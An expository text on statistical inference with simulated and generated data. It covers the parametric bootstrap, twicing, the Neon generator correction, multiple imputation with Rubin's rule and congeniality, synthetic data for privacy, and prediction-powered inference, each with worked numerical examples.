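In high dimensions, many small errors can add up to a model far from the truth. Suppose a study estimates 50 means, each truly 0.1, from 100 observations apiece with variance 1. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The sum of the squared true means is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, but each squared estimate is too large by 0.01 on average, so the sum of squares in the fitted model averages 1.0. The parametric bootstrap therefore simulates data from a model whose sum of squares is, on average, twice the true value, and refitting the model to those data raises the average to 1.5.

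*An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) examines logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, when the number of predictors is a substantial fraction of the number of observations. In this setting, the standard parametric bootstrap and resampling the data both give incorrect distributions for the coefficients. The paper proposes shrinking the fitted coefficients towards zero before simulating, so that the simulated effects are closer in strength to the true ones.

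The parametric bootstrap can work even when there are more variables than observations. Giessing and Fan (2020), in *Bootstrapping ℓp-Statistics in High Dimensions*, study the overall size of a vector of averages in this setting. They simulate from a normal distribution with an estimated covariance matrix, which records how the variables vary together, and prove that the method is consistent under conditions on the covariances and on how often extreme values occur. The ordinary sample covariance matrix is a poor estimate here, so it helps to use any known structure, such as most covariances being near zero.

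### Neural networks as simulators

With a neural generator, researchers can simulate data without choosing a formula for the distribution. Tran, Ye and colleagues (2026) test two kinds in *Generative modeling for the bootstrap*. A GAN trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated data from real data. A flow turns random noise into data through a series of reversible steps, which gives it an explicit density.

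Tran and colleagues prove that bootstrapping from a neural generator is consistent for a broad class of well-behaved estimators if the generated distribution converges to the true one, however slowly. This condition is much weaker than the one CTGAN failed to meet when intervals for a population's average age were centred on its generated data. Tran and colleagues instead centre the interval on the estimate from the real data and use the generator only to measure how widely estimates scatter. To measure the scatter correctly, they compare each refit with the parameter's value in the generator's own distribution, which they calculate from 50,000 generated draws.

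They also prove consistency for isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can only rise and whose error, like the Grenander estimator's, shrinks like n^(−1/3). This case requires a generator with a smooth density. Suitably constrained and well-trained flows meet the requirement, but the paper has no comparable guarantee for GANs. The simulations used 500 repetitions per setting and 1,000 simulated datasets in each. The smoothed bootstrap in the comparison draws from a simple blurred version of the data. These are some of the results for intervals and regions meant to contain the truth 95% of the time:

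| Setting | Resampling | Smoothed bootstrap | GAN | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 23 predictors, n = 2,000 | 98.4% | 77.0% | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| Linear regression, 99 predictors, n = 500 | 99.0% | 93.6% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Linear regression, 99 predictors, n = 2,000 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Isotonic regression, n = 1,000 | 70.2% | 98.4% | 94.8% | 97.4% |
| Isotonic regression, n = 3,000 | 76.2% | 95.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% |

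The isotonic results are more impressive because resampling fails badly there and both neural methods come close to 95%. But the simple smoothed bootstrap does about as well, and the test case was easy, a straight line with very little noise. In the regressions with 99 predictors, the flow's regions contained the truth in nearly every repetition, so they were wider than necessary. The theory doesn't cover such high dimensions.

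### Subtracting the bias

If the refits are systematically lower than the fit, the fit is probably lower than the truth by a similar amount. Subtracting the estimated bias gives

corrected estimate = fit − (average refit − fit) = 2 × fit − average refit.

In the variance example, the formula that divides by n has an expected value of (n − 1)/n times the true variance. With n = 10 and a true variance of 1, the expected fit is 0.90. Refitting to simulated data shrinks the expected value by the same factor again, to 0.81. The expected corrected value is 2 × 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.99, so the bias shrinks from −0.10 to −0.01. In general, it shrinks from −1/n to −1/n² times the true variance.

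An analyst who replaced the fit with a refit would make the estimate worse, lowering its expected value from 0.90 to 0.81, and ten rounds of refitting would lower it to 0.31. Retraining repeats the bias, whereas the bootstrap uses the same simulated data to estimate the bias and subtract it. Awan and Cai's correction has the same form, but it uses a single refit to cancel the random error in one generated dataset, while the bootstrap averages over many refits so that only the systematic error remains.

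Removing bias can make an estimate less accurate. In this example the corrected estimate is 1.1 times the fit, so its variance is 1.21 times as large, up from 0.180 to 0.218. The correction removes nearly all of the bias, but the mean squared error rises from 0.180 + 0.010 = 0.190 to about 0.218.

For the sum of 50 squared means, by contrast, the fit averages 1.0 and the refits average 1.5, so the corrected value averages 2 × 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is the true value. The average refit exceeds the fit by 0.5 whatever the fit is, so the correction subtracts a constant and leaves the variance at 0.03. The mean squared error falls from 0.28 to 0.03. Correction helps when the bias is large compared with the random error and the correction adds little error of its own.

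The correction also depends on the model being right, because the parametric bootstrap can reveal only the errors that a procedure makes when its own model is true. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, the simulated data follow the line, and the refits average out to the same line. The estimated bias is zero, even though the line misses the curve.

### Twicing

The same correction applies to curves. A linear smoother replaces each noisy reading with a weighted average of the readings around it. If Y is the list of n readings, the smoothed values are SY, where S is a matrix of weights. Averaging removes noise, but it also lowers peaks and fills in valleys. The bootstrap correction goes as follows:

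1. The fit is SY.
2. Treat the fit as the true curve and add new noise e with mean zero, giving SY + e.
3. Smooth the result, giving S²Y + Se. The average refit is S²Y.
4. The estimated bias is S²Y − SY.
5. Subtract it from the fit, giving SY − (S²Y − SY) = (2S − S²)Y.

John Tukey derived the same estimator differently in the 1970s and called it twicing. He smoothed the data, smoothed the residuals, and added the two results, which gives SY + S(Y − SY) = (2S − S²)Y. *Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting* (Cornillon, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2008) shows that smoothing the residuals amounts to plugging the fitted curve into the formula for the bias. In self-distillation terms, twicing is retraining with a mixing weight of −1.

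To see what twicing costs, think of the data as a sum of patterns, from slow waves to fast ones. Many smoothers multiply each pattern by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Twicing changes the factor to 2λ − λ², which is 1 − (1 − λ)². The share of the pattern lost falls from 1 − λ to (1 − λ)², while the variance rises from λ² to (2λ − λ²)² times that of the noise. Here are the numbers for λ = 0.5 and a noise variance of 1:

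| Estimate | Share of pattern lost | Variance | Mean squared error, pattern of size 2 | Mean squared error, pattern of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, S | 50% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Refit to its own predictions, S² | 75% | 0.06 | 2.31 | 0.20 |
| Twicing, 2S − S² | 25% | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Twicing is best for the strong pattern, and refitting is best for the weak one, which is mostly noise. Subtracting the refit is better if the original fit smoothed too much, and adopting it is better if the original fit smoothed too little.

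Twicing can be repeated. After k rounds, counting the original fit as the first, the curve is missing a share (1 − λ)^k of each pattern, so with more rounds the bias keeps falling and the variance keeps rising until the curve passes through every noisy point. Cornillon and colleagues tried this on 50 noisy points from a wave, starting with a smoother so heavy that its output was nearly flat. After 500 rounds the curve was very close to the true wave, but after 100,000 it was worse. Repeated twicing is the same as L2 boosting, a machine-learning method that repeatedly fits a model to the remaining errors.

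Some smoothers are unsuitable for this. A simple average of the ten nearest readings can turn a fast wave upside down, which makes λ negative and 1 − λ greater than 1. Each correction then increases the error, and in the same experiment the curve diverged within five rounds. Twicing leaves a least-squares line unchanged, because S² = S.

Cornillon, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Recursive Bias Estimation for multivariate regression smoothers*, choose the number of rounds by generalised cross-validation, which estimates prediction error from the training data. On a standard dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods with 13 predictors of house prices, their method cut prediction error on held-out data by 20%.

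### Moving an image generator away from its own samples

Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, use a similar subtraction to improve image generators. They begin with a trained generator whose weights are θ_r, the numbers that determine its output. They generate a set of images, fine-tune the generator on them briefly, and get new weights θ_s. The fine-tuned generator is worse. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

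θ_Neon = θ_r − w(θ_s − θ_r) = (1 + w)θ_r − wθ_s,

where w > 0 sets the size of the step. With w = 1 this is 2θ_r − θ_s, which looks just like the bootstrap's bias correction.

The main result is for xAR-L, a generator that builds images piece by piece, on ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing generated and real images using features from an image-recognition network, and a lower score is better. Neon reduced the FID from 1.28 to 1.02, a record at the time, with 750,000 generated images and 0.36% more training compute. With 1,000 images, it reached 1.05. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Neon reduced the FID of a diffusion model from 1.78 to 1.38.

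A short calculation shows when Neon's step helps. Let g_s and g_r be the gradients of the loss on generated and real images, both at θ_r. Brief fine-tuning at a learning rate α moves the weights by about −αg_s, so Neon moves them by about +wαg_s. This changes the loss on real images by roughly wα(g_r · g_s). If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and a small enough step lowers the real loss, though too large a step overshoots. Neon therefore improves the model on real images when a little self-training would have made it worse, provided the step is small.

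Alemohammad and colleagues attribute the opposing gradients to how generators sample. Most samplers favour likely outputs, either by choosing among only the most probable options at each step or by following the requested category more closely than the model's own probabilities would. The generated images therefore contain too many common types and too few rare ones. Fine-tuning on them strengthens this imbalance, and Neon reverses it. They prove that the gradients oppose each other when the sampler's bias points against the model's remaining error and that error is small enough.

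The experiments support this explanation. As w increased for the diffusion model on CIFAR-10, the generated images covered more of the variety in real ones, up to a point, but fewer of them looked realistic. Replacing the generated images with corrupted real photographs gave no improvement, so the method does not work with just any bad data. Images from a different kind of generator did help, though less than the model's own.

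Neon resembles bootstrap bias correction only by analogy. The bootstrap repeats the whole estimation many times on faithful simulations to measure the estimator's bias. Neon fine-tunes once, from trained weights, and relies on the simulations being unfaithful. If the sampler drew exactly from the fitted distribution and fine-tuning maximised likelihood, the average gradient at θ_r would be zero, leaving no systematic direction to reverse. The bootstrap formula also fixes the size of its correction, whereas the researchers chose w by searching for the lowest FID. That search needs statistics from real images, and the researchers also used FID to report the result.

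Neon can also make a generator worse. Suppose 75% of real dog photographs show the dog standing, the generator gives that pose a probability of 80%, and its sampler produces it 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on those samples might raise the probability to 82%, and Neon with w = 1 would then lower it to 78%, closer to the truth. If the generator had started at 70% instead, fine-tuning on the same samples would have improved it, and Neon would have moved it further from the truth. The same would happen to the generator at 80% if its sampler favoured unlikely outputs and produced standing dogs only 70% of the time. Alemohammad and colleagues identify such diversity-seeking samplers as the case where ordinary self-training should help and Neon should do harm, but they note that these samplers are rare in practice.

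## What does multiple imputation add to incomplete data?

Multiple imputation accurately measures how much precision is lost to missing values. It fills each gap several times with random draws from a fitted model, and the analyst then sees how much the results vary. The imputer, who fills the gaps, is often a different person from the analyst and may have data the analyst has never seen. If so, the filled-in values can make the analyst's estimate more precise than any the analyst could have computed alone.

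### Rubin's rule

Suppose a survey sets out to measure 100 people and reaches only 60 of them, purely by chance. The measurements have a known variance of 1, and the 60 average 3.00. The procedure, which Murray (2018) reviews in *Multiple Imputation*, goes like this:

1. Draw the parameter. The 60 values leave the population mean uncertain by about 0.13, so the imputer draws a plausible mean from a normal distribution centred on 3.00 with that standard deviation. Say it comes out as 3.08.
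2. Draw the 40 missing values from a normal distribution with mean 3.08 and variance 1.
3. Analyse the completed dataset as if it were real. Here that means taking the average of all 100 values and its usual variance, 1/100.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are m completed datasets, then combine the results.

The combined estimate is the average of the m estimates. Rubin's rule gives its variance:

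T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

T is the total variance. W, the within-imputation variance, is the average of the variances from the m analyses, and it estimates what the variance would be if nothing were missing. B, the between-imputation variance, is the variance of the m estimates around their own average, and it measures the uncertainty that the missing values add. The extra B/m is noise from using m imputations instead of an unlimited number.

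In the survey, W is 0.0100. Each completed average is 0.6 times the observed average plus 0.4 times the average of the imputed values. The imputed average has variance 1/60 from the drawn mean, plus 1/40 from the scatter of the 40 imputed values around that mean. So B = 0.4² × (1/60 + 1/40) = 0.0067.

With unlimited imputations, T = 0.0100 + 0.0067 = 0.0167, which is exactly 1/60, the variance of the average of the 60 observed values. With m = 5, T is 0.0180. An analyst who treats one imputed dataset as real reports a variance of 0.0100 for its average, but the true variance is 0.0233. The resulting 95% interval contains the population mean only 80% of the time.

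With unlimited imputations, the fraction of missing information is B/T, here 0.0067/0.0167 = 0.4. This matches the loss of Fisher information, since the full sample would carry 100 units about the mean and the observed values carry 60. The fraction also shows how many imputations are enough, because using m of them raises the variance by the fraction divided by m, or 8% for five imputations and 2% for twenty. With few imputations, B is a rough estimate, so the interval uses a t-distribution and is slightly wider still. For the survey with m = 5, the multiplier is about 2.08 instead of 1.96. Five imputations were once typical, but Bartlett and Hughes (2019), in *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification*, note that analysts now often choose 100 or more.

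Imputing the 40 missing values only reproduced what the analyst could have had by ignoring them. The method helps when a dataset has many variables with gaps in different places. If each of ten variables is missing for 5% of people, independently, then only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of people have complete records. A regression that drops incomplete records loses 40% of the sample, although only 5% of the values are missing. Imputation lets the analyst keep the values those people did give. It also lets the people who build a database fill in the gaps and leave the analysis to its users. Rubin (1996), in *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, explains that he designed the method for public databases whose builders and users are different people, and whose users generally have software only for complete data.

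### Why the imputer must redraw the parameter

If we skip step 1, we draw the missing values around 3.00 every time. The imputed averages then vary only because of the scatter of 40 values, so B falls to 0.4²/40 = 0.0040 and T to 0.0140. The true variance is still 0.0167, because estimating the mean from the 60 observed values is as uncertain as before. As a result, the 95% interval contains the population mean only 93% of the time.

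That loss is small, but it grows quickly with the share of values missing, f. In this example, skipping step 1 multiplies the reported variance by 1 − f². With 80% missing, the reported variance is 36% of the true variance, and the interval contains the mean only 76% of the time.

Imputations that carry the right amount of variation are called proper. Murray points out that several reasonable-looking methods are not proper, including filling gaps with values picked at random from the observed ones. A Bayesian model does step 1 automatically, since it has a posterior distribution to draw parameters from. Without a posterior distribution, refitting the model to a bootstrap sample before each round of imputation has much the same effect.

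### When the imputer knows more than the analyst

Now suppose the imputer has a covariate for all 100 people, such as last year's measurement, and that it has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. The imputer fits a regression to the 60 complete cases and uses it to fill in the other 40. The covariate explains 0.8² = 64% of the outcome's variance, so a variance of only 0.36 is left around the regression line. Ignoring the small error in the slope,

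B = 0.4² × (0.36/60 + 0.36/40) = 0.0024,

and T = 0.0100 + 0.0024 = 0.0124. The fraction of missing information has fallen from 0.4 to 0.19. An analyst who averages the completed datasets gets the precision of about 81 observed values, even if the imputer never releases the covariate.

This is consistent with the theorem that samples from a fitted model add no information to the data it was fitted to. Those data include the covariate, which is an external signal to an analyst who doesn't have it. With the covariate, the analyst could reach 0.0124 directly by regression. The same arithmetic applies when analysts use a few real labels to correct many model predictions.

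Extra variables can also remove bias. Xie and Meng (2017), in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, imagine a survey of the incomes of Asian Americans in which both income and willingness to answer depend on whether a person was born in the United States. Suppose, for illustration, that the US-born half averages $80,000 and 80% of them answer, while the foreign-born half averages $60,000 and 40% answer. The people who answer average $73,300, but the true average is $70,000. An imputer who knows where people were born and fills in the two groups separately will get $70,000 on average, and the analyst benefits even without information about birthplace.

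Kavelaars, Van Buuren and Van Ginkel (2019), in *Multiple imputation in data that grow over time*, used data from a Dutch study of children born very early or very small in 1983. They analysed twice whether catching up in weight during the first year of life predicted height at age 14. When the imputation model used data up to age 14, the estimated effect was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.60. When it also used data collected at age 19, the estimate was 0.32, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.62. The later data narrowed the interval a little and raised the estimate, and together these changes made an inconclusive result significant. Kavelaars and colleagues worry about replication, because the same analysis of the same children gave two different results.

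### Congeniality and superefficiency

Rubin's rule has a simple justification when the imputer and the analyst make the same assumptions. *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input* (Meng, 1994) introduced the term "uncongenial" for cases where they don't. An analysis is congenial to an imputation model if a single Bayesian model meets two conditions. On complete data, its posterior mean and variance match the analyst's estimate and reported variance. On incomplete data, it predicts the missing values with the same distribution that the imputer draws from. Rubin's rule with unlimited imputations then gives the same answer as fitting that Bayesian model to the incomplete data.

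Congeniality depends on the estimate as well as the model. For example, if the imputer assumes a normal distribution with variance 1, the sample average is congenial but the sample median isn't, because the median is not the best estimate under that model. Xie and Meng think uncongeniality is the norm in practice.

It can push the reported variance in either direction. In one of their examples, the imputer knows that the missing values have a different variance from the observed ones, and the analyst doesn't. With the survey's numbers and a variance of 0.25 for the 40 missing values, T is 0.0107, but the true variance of the combined estimate is still 0.0167, so the 95% interval contains the mean only 88% of the time. If the missing values have a variance of 4, T is 0.0407, more than twice the true variance.

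The problem here comes from the analyst's estimator, which weights every value equally. If the missing values have a variance of 4, the average of all 100 real values would have a variance of 0.0220, so adding the 40 missing values would make the estimate less precise. Rubin's rule assumes this cannot happen, because it requires the analyst's estimator to be self-efficient, meaning that no weighted combination of the full-data and observed-data estimates improves on the full-data estimate.

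Xie and Meng also prove that doubling T is always enough to protect against uncongeniality, as long as both models include the truth as a possibility. For a single quantity, a less conservative fix is to add the standard errors √W and √B instead of the variances, then square the sum. When the missing values have a variance of 0.25, this gives (0.084 + 0.061)² ≈ 0.0208, which is above 0.0167.

Uncongeniality can also benefit the analyst. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 60 observed in each and a variance of 1. The two population means are in fact equal. The imputer assumes so and fills every gap using all 120 observed values, while the analyst estimates each group's mean separately. Xie and Meng's formulas then give these variances for one group's mean:

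| | Variance |
|---|---|
| Average of the group's 60 observed values | 0.0167 |
| Variance reported by Rubin's rule | 0.0153 |
| True variance of the multiple-imputation estimate | 0.0113 |

The estimate is superefficient, meaning it is more precise than the best estimate the analyst could make from the observed values under the analyst's own model. Rubin's rule overstates its variance, so the interval is wider than necessary and contains the true mean about 98% of the time. It is still narrower than the interval the analyst would have computed from the 60 values.

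### When the imputer is wrong

The gain disappears if the imputer's extra assumption is false. Suppose the two groups' means differ by 0.5. The imputed values for the lower group are then too high by 0.25 on average, and they make up 40% of the group, so the group's estimated mean is too high by 0.10. Its mean squared error rises to 0.0213, compared with 0.0167 from ignoring the missing values. The 95% interval contains the true mean 91% of the time. With ten times as many people in each group, that falls to 24%, because the interval narrows while the bias stays the same.

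The damage is greatest when the analyst is studying what the imputer left out. An analyst comparing the two groups will find a difference of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because the observed 60% of values differ by 0.5 and the imputed ones don't differ. Leaving the group label out of the imputation model has this effect even if the imputer doesn't believe that the groups are equal.

D'Agostino McGowan (2025), in *The Role of Congeniality in Multiple Imputation for Doubly Robust Causal Estimation*, measured this kind of damage by simulation. The true effect of a treatment was 1. About 20% of people were missing a confounder, a variable that influences both who gets treated and how they fare. She imputed it 20 times, leaving out a different variable in each version, and ran every version 500 times. These are the results when everything else was correct:

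| Left out of the imputation model | Average estimate, 500 people | Coverage of 95% interval, 500 people | Coverage, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 92% | 93% |
| A variable that affects only the outcome | 0.92 | 93% | 73% |
| The outcome | 0.87 | 88% | 47% |
| The treatment | 0.80 | 52% | 2% |

The analysis used a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of who gets treated with a model of the outcome and needs only one of them to be right. This did not protect it against errors in the imputations. The second row is surprising because the omitted variable is unrelated to the confounder in the population. The two are related among people with the same outcome, though, since someone who did well despite a poor value of one probably had a good value of the other. An imputation model that includes the outcome must therefore include the omitted variable too. Modeling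 a variable's curved effect as a straight line did about as much harm as leaving the variable out.

Imputations can also go out of date. Kavelaars and colleagues simulated studies with two waves of data and kept the wave-one imputations when wave two arrived. When variables were more strongly related across waves than within them, and some people with gaps in wave one had data in wave two, intervals for the regression coefficients contained the true value as little as 1.9% of the time.

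The usual advice is to include more in the imputation model than any analyst is likely to need. Xie and Meng's theory supports this advice. If the imputer assumes less than the analyst, and the analyst's estimator is self-efficient, Rubin's rule gives valid intervals. In D'Agostino McGowan's simulations, an overly flexible imputation model also gave nearly unbiased estimates, though in some settings it did poorly with only 100 people.

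The bootstrap can correct the variance estimate. Bartlett and Hughes recommend resampling the people first and then imputing within each resample, which gives valid intervals even without congeniality, whereas imputing before resampling generally does not. With 1,000 resamples and 100 imputations in each, this takes 100,000 analyses, but a variant of the method needs only two imputations per resample. The bootstrap can't fix a biased estimate, and bias seems to be the more common problem. Murray quotes the statistician Jerome Reiter, who finds that very poor coverage more often comes from biased imputations than from errors in Rubin's variance formula.

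### Artificial records released for privacy

Statistical agencies use the same methods to protect the privacy of people in their surveys. In a partly synthetic dataset, the agency keeps the original respondents but replaces some of their values with draws from a model. The US Federal Reserve Board has replaced dollar amounts that might identify someone in its Survey of Consumer Finances this way. In a fully synthetic dataset, which Rubin proposed in 1993, the agency samples new members of the population and releases only imputed values for them. In both cases, the agency releases several versions of the dataset, and the analyst combines the results from each.

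Rubin's rule for missing data gives the wrong variance for both. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin (2003), in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation*, developed the rule for fully synthetic data, and Reiter (2003), in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*, the one for partly synthetic data. Here is how the three compare for the average of 100 values with variance 1, using five completed or released datasets:

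| Case | W | B | Correct rule | Variance by that rule | Variance by missing-data rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of the 100 values are missing | 0.0100 | 0.0067 | W + (1 + 1/m)B | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |
| The agency replaces 40 of the 100 values | 0.0100 | 0.0080 | W + B/m | 0.0116 | 0.0196 |
| The agency releases 400 artificial records per dataset | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | (1 + 1/m)B − W | 0.0125 | 0.0175 |

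When 40 of 100 values are missing, even unlimited imputations give the analyst only the precision of the 60 observed values. By contrast, an agency that replaces 40 values has seen all 100, and it fits its model to the 40 it will replace. Averaging over unlimited releases would therefore give the analyst the average of all 100 original values, which has a variance of 0.0100. Using only m releases adds just B/m to that variance.

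With fully synthetic data, W measures the sampling noise in the artificial records. It is 0.0025 because each release has 400 records, and the agency could make it as small as it liked by putting more records in each release. B includes the error from the real data. It combines the uncertainty about the population mean (0.0100) with the sampling noise of 400 artificial records (0.0025), so subtracting W from B leaves 0.0100. Although the five releases hold 2,000 artificial records in total, the mean estimated from them still has a higher variance than the mean of the 100 real values.

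Reiter tested the rules on samples of 100 values, replacing 20 at random and releasing five versions of each sample. The 95% intervals from his rule contained the true mean 94.5% of the time, and those from the missing-data rule did so 96.7% of the time. When he replaced a whole variable in a larger example, the missing-data rule overstated the variance by a factor of about two or more. The rule for fully synthetic data failed on the samples of 100, giving a negative variance estimate in all 5,000 runs.

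In another test, Reiter replaced only the largest values, as an agency might do with high incomes. Drawing the replacements from the other large values worked well, but drawing them from the whole sample pulled the average far too low. No combining rule can correct this bias, and the intervals contained the true mean only 21% of the time.

An agency replacing values can, however, skip redrawing the parameters. *Inferentially valid partially synthetic data* argues that drawing from the posterior predictive distribution is unnecessary in this case. In the survey, if the agency always draws its 40 replacements around their fitted mean, B falls to 0.0040 and the rule gives 0.0108, which is the true variance. With missing data, the redrawn parameter represents uncertainty about values nobody has seen. The agency has seen the values it replaces, so redrawing only adds noise.

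### Training on several generated datasets

Several generated datasets can also improve a prediction model. The developer trains one learner on each dataset and averages their predictions, which makes an ensemble. Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, work out how much this helps. The expected squared error of an ensemble over m datasets is

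(MV + SDV)/m + RDV + bias² + noise.

MV is how much a learner's predictions vary between datasets drawn from the same fitted generator. SDV is the variation that comes from refitting the generator for each dataset, much as an imputer redraws the parameters. RDV is the variation due to which real data the developer collected. The bias comes from both the generator and the learner, and the noise is the part of the outcome that nobody can predict. Only MV and SDV shrink as m grows because, as with imputation, averaging reduces the randomness introduced by the generated data but not the error in the real data.

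Using m datasets therefore gives a share 1 − 1/m of the possible improvement, which is half with two datasets, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The errors with one and two datasets are enough to predict the error with any larger number. If the error is 10 with one dataset and 8 with two, the largest possible reduction from the one-dataset error is 2 × (10 − 8) = 4, to an error of 6, and ten datasets should bring it to 6.4. One very large dataset generally helps less than many separate ones, because it can reduce MV but not SDV.

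The gain depends heavily on the learner. Suppose outcomes scatter around a curve with variance 1. A nearest-neighbour learner copies the outcome of the closest record, so its prediction includes all of that record's scatter. If the generator has learned the curve well, averaging over ten generated datasets cuts this variance from 1 to about 0.1. The predictions of a linear regression with five coefficients and 1,000 records have an average variance of only 0.005, so averaging can remove very little.

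Räisä and Honkela found this pattern in experiments on seven real datasets, four with a number to predict and three with a category. They generated up to 32 synthetic datasets from each, trained a range of learners on them and tested the learners on real examples held out from the start. Error generally fell as the number of synthetic datasets grew. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour learners improved the most, and ridge regression improved little or not at all. Forecasts of the error based on two synthetic datasets were very accurate for two of the seven real datasets and reasonably accurate for the rest.

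They also tried generators with differential privacy. One method adds privacy noise to a summary of the real data once and generates every dataset from that summary, so extra datasets don't weaken the privacy guarantee. The second method splits its privacy budget across the datasets, so each dataset gets noisier as their number grows. More datasets almost always helped with both methods, which was unexpected for the second. The second method also had lower error throughout.

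These experiments compare many generated datasets with one, and a single decision tree is a weak baseline. A random forest already averages many trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample of the real data, and the 1 − 1/m rule also applies to it. A developer who can use the real data could therefore get much of the same reduction in variance without a generator. To do better, the generator would have to approximate the population better than resampling does. A generator that returned the real records would produce identical datasets, so averaging over them would change nothing.

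## How can a few real labels make many predictions safe to use?

An analyst can use a few real labels to measure how wrong a model's predictions are on average, then correct an estimate based on thousands of predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a general method, known as PPI. PPI doesn't need a good model to give valid intervals, because it measures the model's error directly, whereas Rubin's rule for multiple imputation gives valid intervals only if the imputation model is roughly right.

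### Measuring the average error

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of online requests are polite. A language model labels 10,000 requests and calls 62% of them polite. People label another 100 requests, chosen at random from the same source, and call 55 of them polite. The model calls 65 of those same 100 polite, so it seems to overstate politeness by 10 percentage points. The PPI estimate is 62 − 10 = 52%. In general,

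estimate = average prediction on the N unlabelled cases + average of (real label − prediction) on the n labelled cases.

If Y is the real label and f is the prediction, the first average has an expected value of E[f] and the second has an expected value of E[Y] − E[f]. These add up to E[Y], the true average, however poor the model is. If a model called every request polite, the first average would be 100% and the second would be −45 points, which add up to the 55% that people found.

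The cancellation requires the labelled cases to be a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones, so that E[f] is the same in both averages. The analyst also must not have trained the model on the labelled cases.

### How much precision the predictions add

The two averages come from separate cases, so their variances add:

variance = Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

With 100 labels and an outcome with variance 1, averaging the labels alone gives an estimate with variance 1/100 = 0.0100. Suppose there are also 10,000 predictions that have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome and that no rescaling or shifting would improve. The predictions then have variance 0.9² = 0.81, and their errors have variance 0.19. The PPI estimate has variance 0.19/100 + 0.81/10,000 ≈ 0.0020, which is what about 500 labels alone would give. Most of this variance comes from the first term, so a million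 predictions would only lower it to 0.0019.

If the predictions have variance 1 and no relation to the outcome, their errors have variance 2. The variance of the estimate rises to 2/100 + 1/10,000 = 0.0201, about the same as using half the labels and no predictions.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the predictions a weight λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average prediction on unlabelled cases − average prediction on labelled cases).

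With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. The variance is lowest at λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)), which the analyst estimates from the data. The middle two rows below use predictions like those in their simulations, where they added random noise to the true outcomes. The variances follow from the formulas, with 100 labels and 10,000 predictions:

| Predictions | Best weight | Variance, labels alone | Variance, weight of 1 | Variance, best weight |
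|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| True outcome plus noise of variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |
| True outcome plus noise of variance 4 | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.0405 | 0.0080 |
| Unrelated to the outcome, variance 1 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0201 | 0.0100 |

Besides switching off bad predictions, tuning can do better than both the labels alone and ordinary PPI. In the second row, neither of those gets the variance below 0.0100, but a weight of one half cuts it to half that.

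The original PPI paper tested the untuned method on datasets with real labels, hiding most of the labels and treating those cases as unlabelled. In the protein study, for example, the researchers had 10,803 data points and asked whether chemical modifications are more common in the disordered parts of proteins. The predictions came from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure. These are the numbers of labels each method needed to reject a null hypothesis at the 95% level:

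| Study | PPI | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Protein modifications | 316 | 799 |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Gene expression in yeast | 764 | 900 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Income | 177 | 282 |

The savings range from 15% to 60%. In every study, an interval computed by treating the predictions as real labels missed the true value. The labelled cases in these tests were chosen at random, so the results don't show how well the method works when they aren't.

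### Training the predictor on the same labels

A flexible model can memorise its training labels. If the politeness model had memorised the 100 human labels, its error on them would be zero, so the correction would be zero too, and the researcher would report the uncorrected average prediction with a very narrow interval.

A researcher who has no outside model can train one on half the labels and measure its error on the other half. That leaves only 50 labels for the correction, so if the predictions again correlate 0.9 with the outcome, the variance is 0.19/50 + 0.81/10,000 ≈ 0.0039 instead of 0.0020.

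Cross-fitting uses every label for both training and correction. The researcher divides the labels into, say, ten groups and trains ten models, each on nine of the groups. The researcher then measures each model's error on the group left out of its training and averages the results to get the final estimate. In simulations, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that this gave narrower and more stable intervals than PPI with half the labels set aside for training, while coverage stayed close to the target.

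### Control variates and missing data

The politeness estimate can also be written as 55 + (62 − 65) = 52. The model classified 65% of the labelled requests as polite but only 62% of the others, which suggests that the 100 labelled requests happened to be politer than usual. PPI therefore lowers the human figure of 55% by 3 points. People who run simulations make the same kind of adjustment using a control variate, a second quantity whose true average they know. They measure how far its sample average is from the true one and use the difference to correct their estimate of the first quantity. The gain is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the 10,000 unlabelled requests are real data.

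Survey statisticians have long used the same formulas. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPI for an average is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling, and that PPI++ is the generalised regression estimator, which dates from the 1970s. The PPI work extends the approach to any machine-learning model and to more quantities, including quantiles and regression coefficients.

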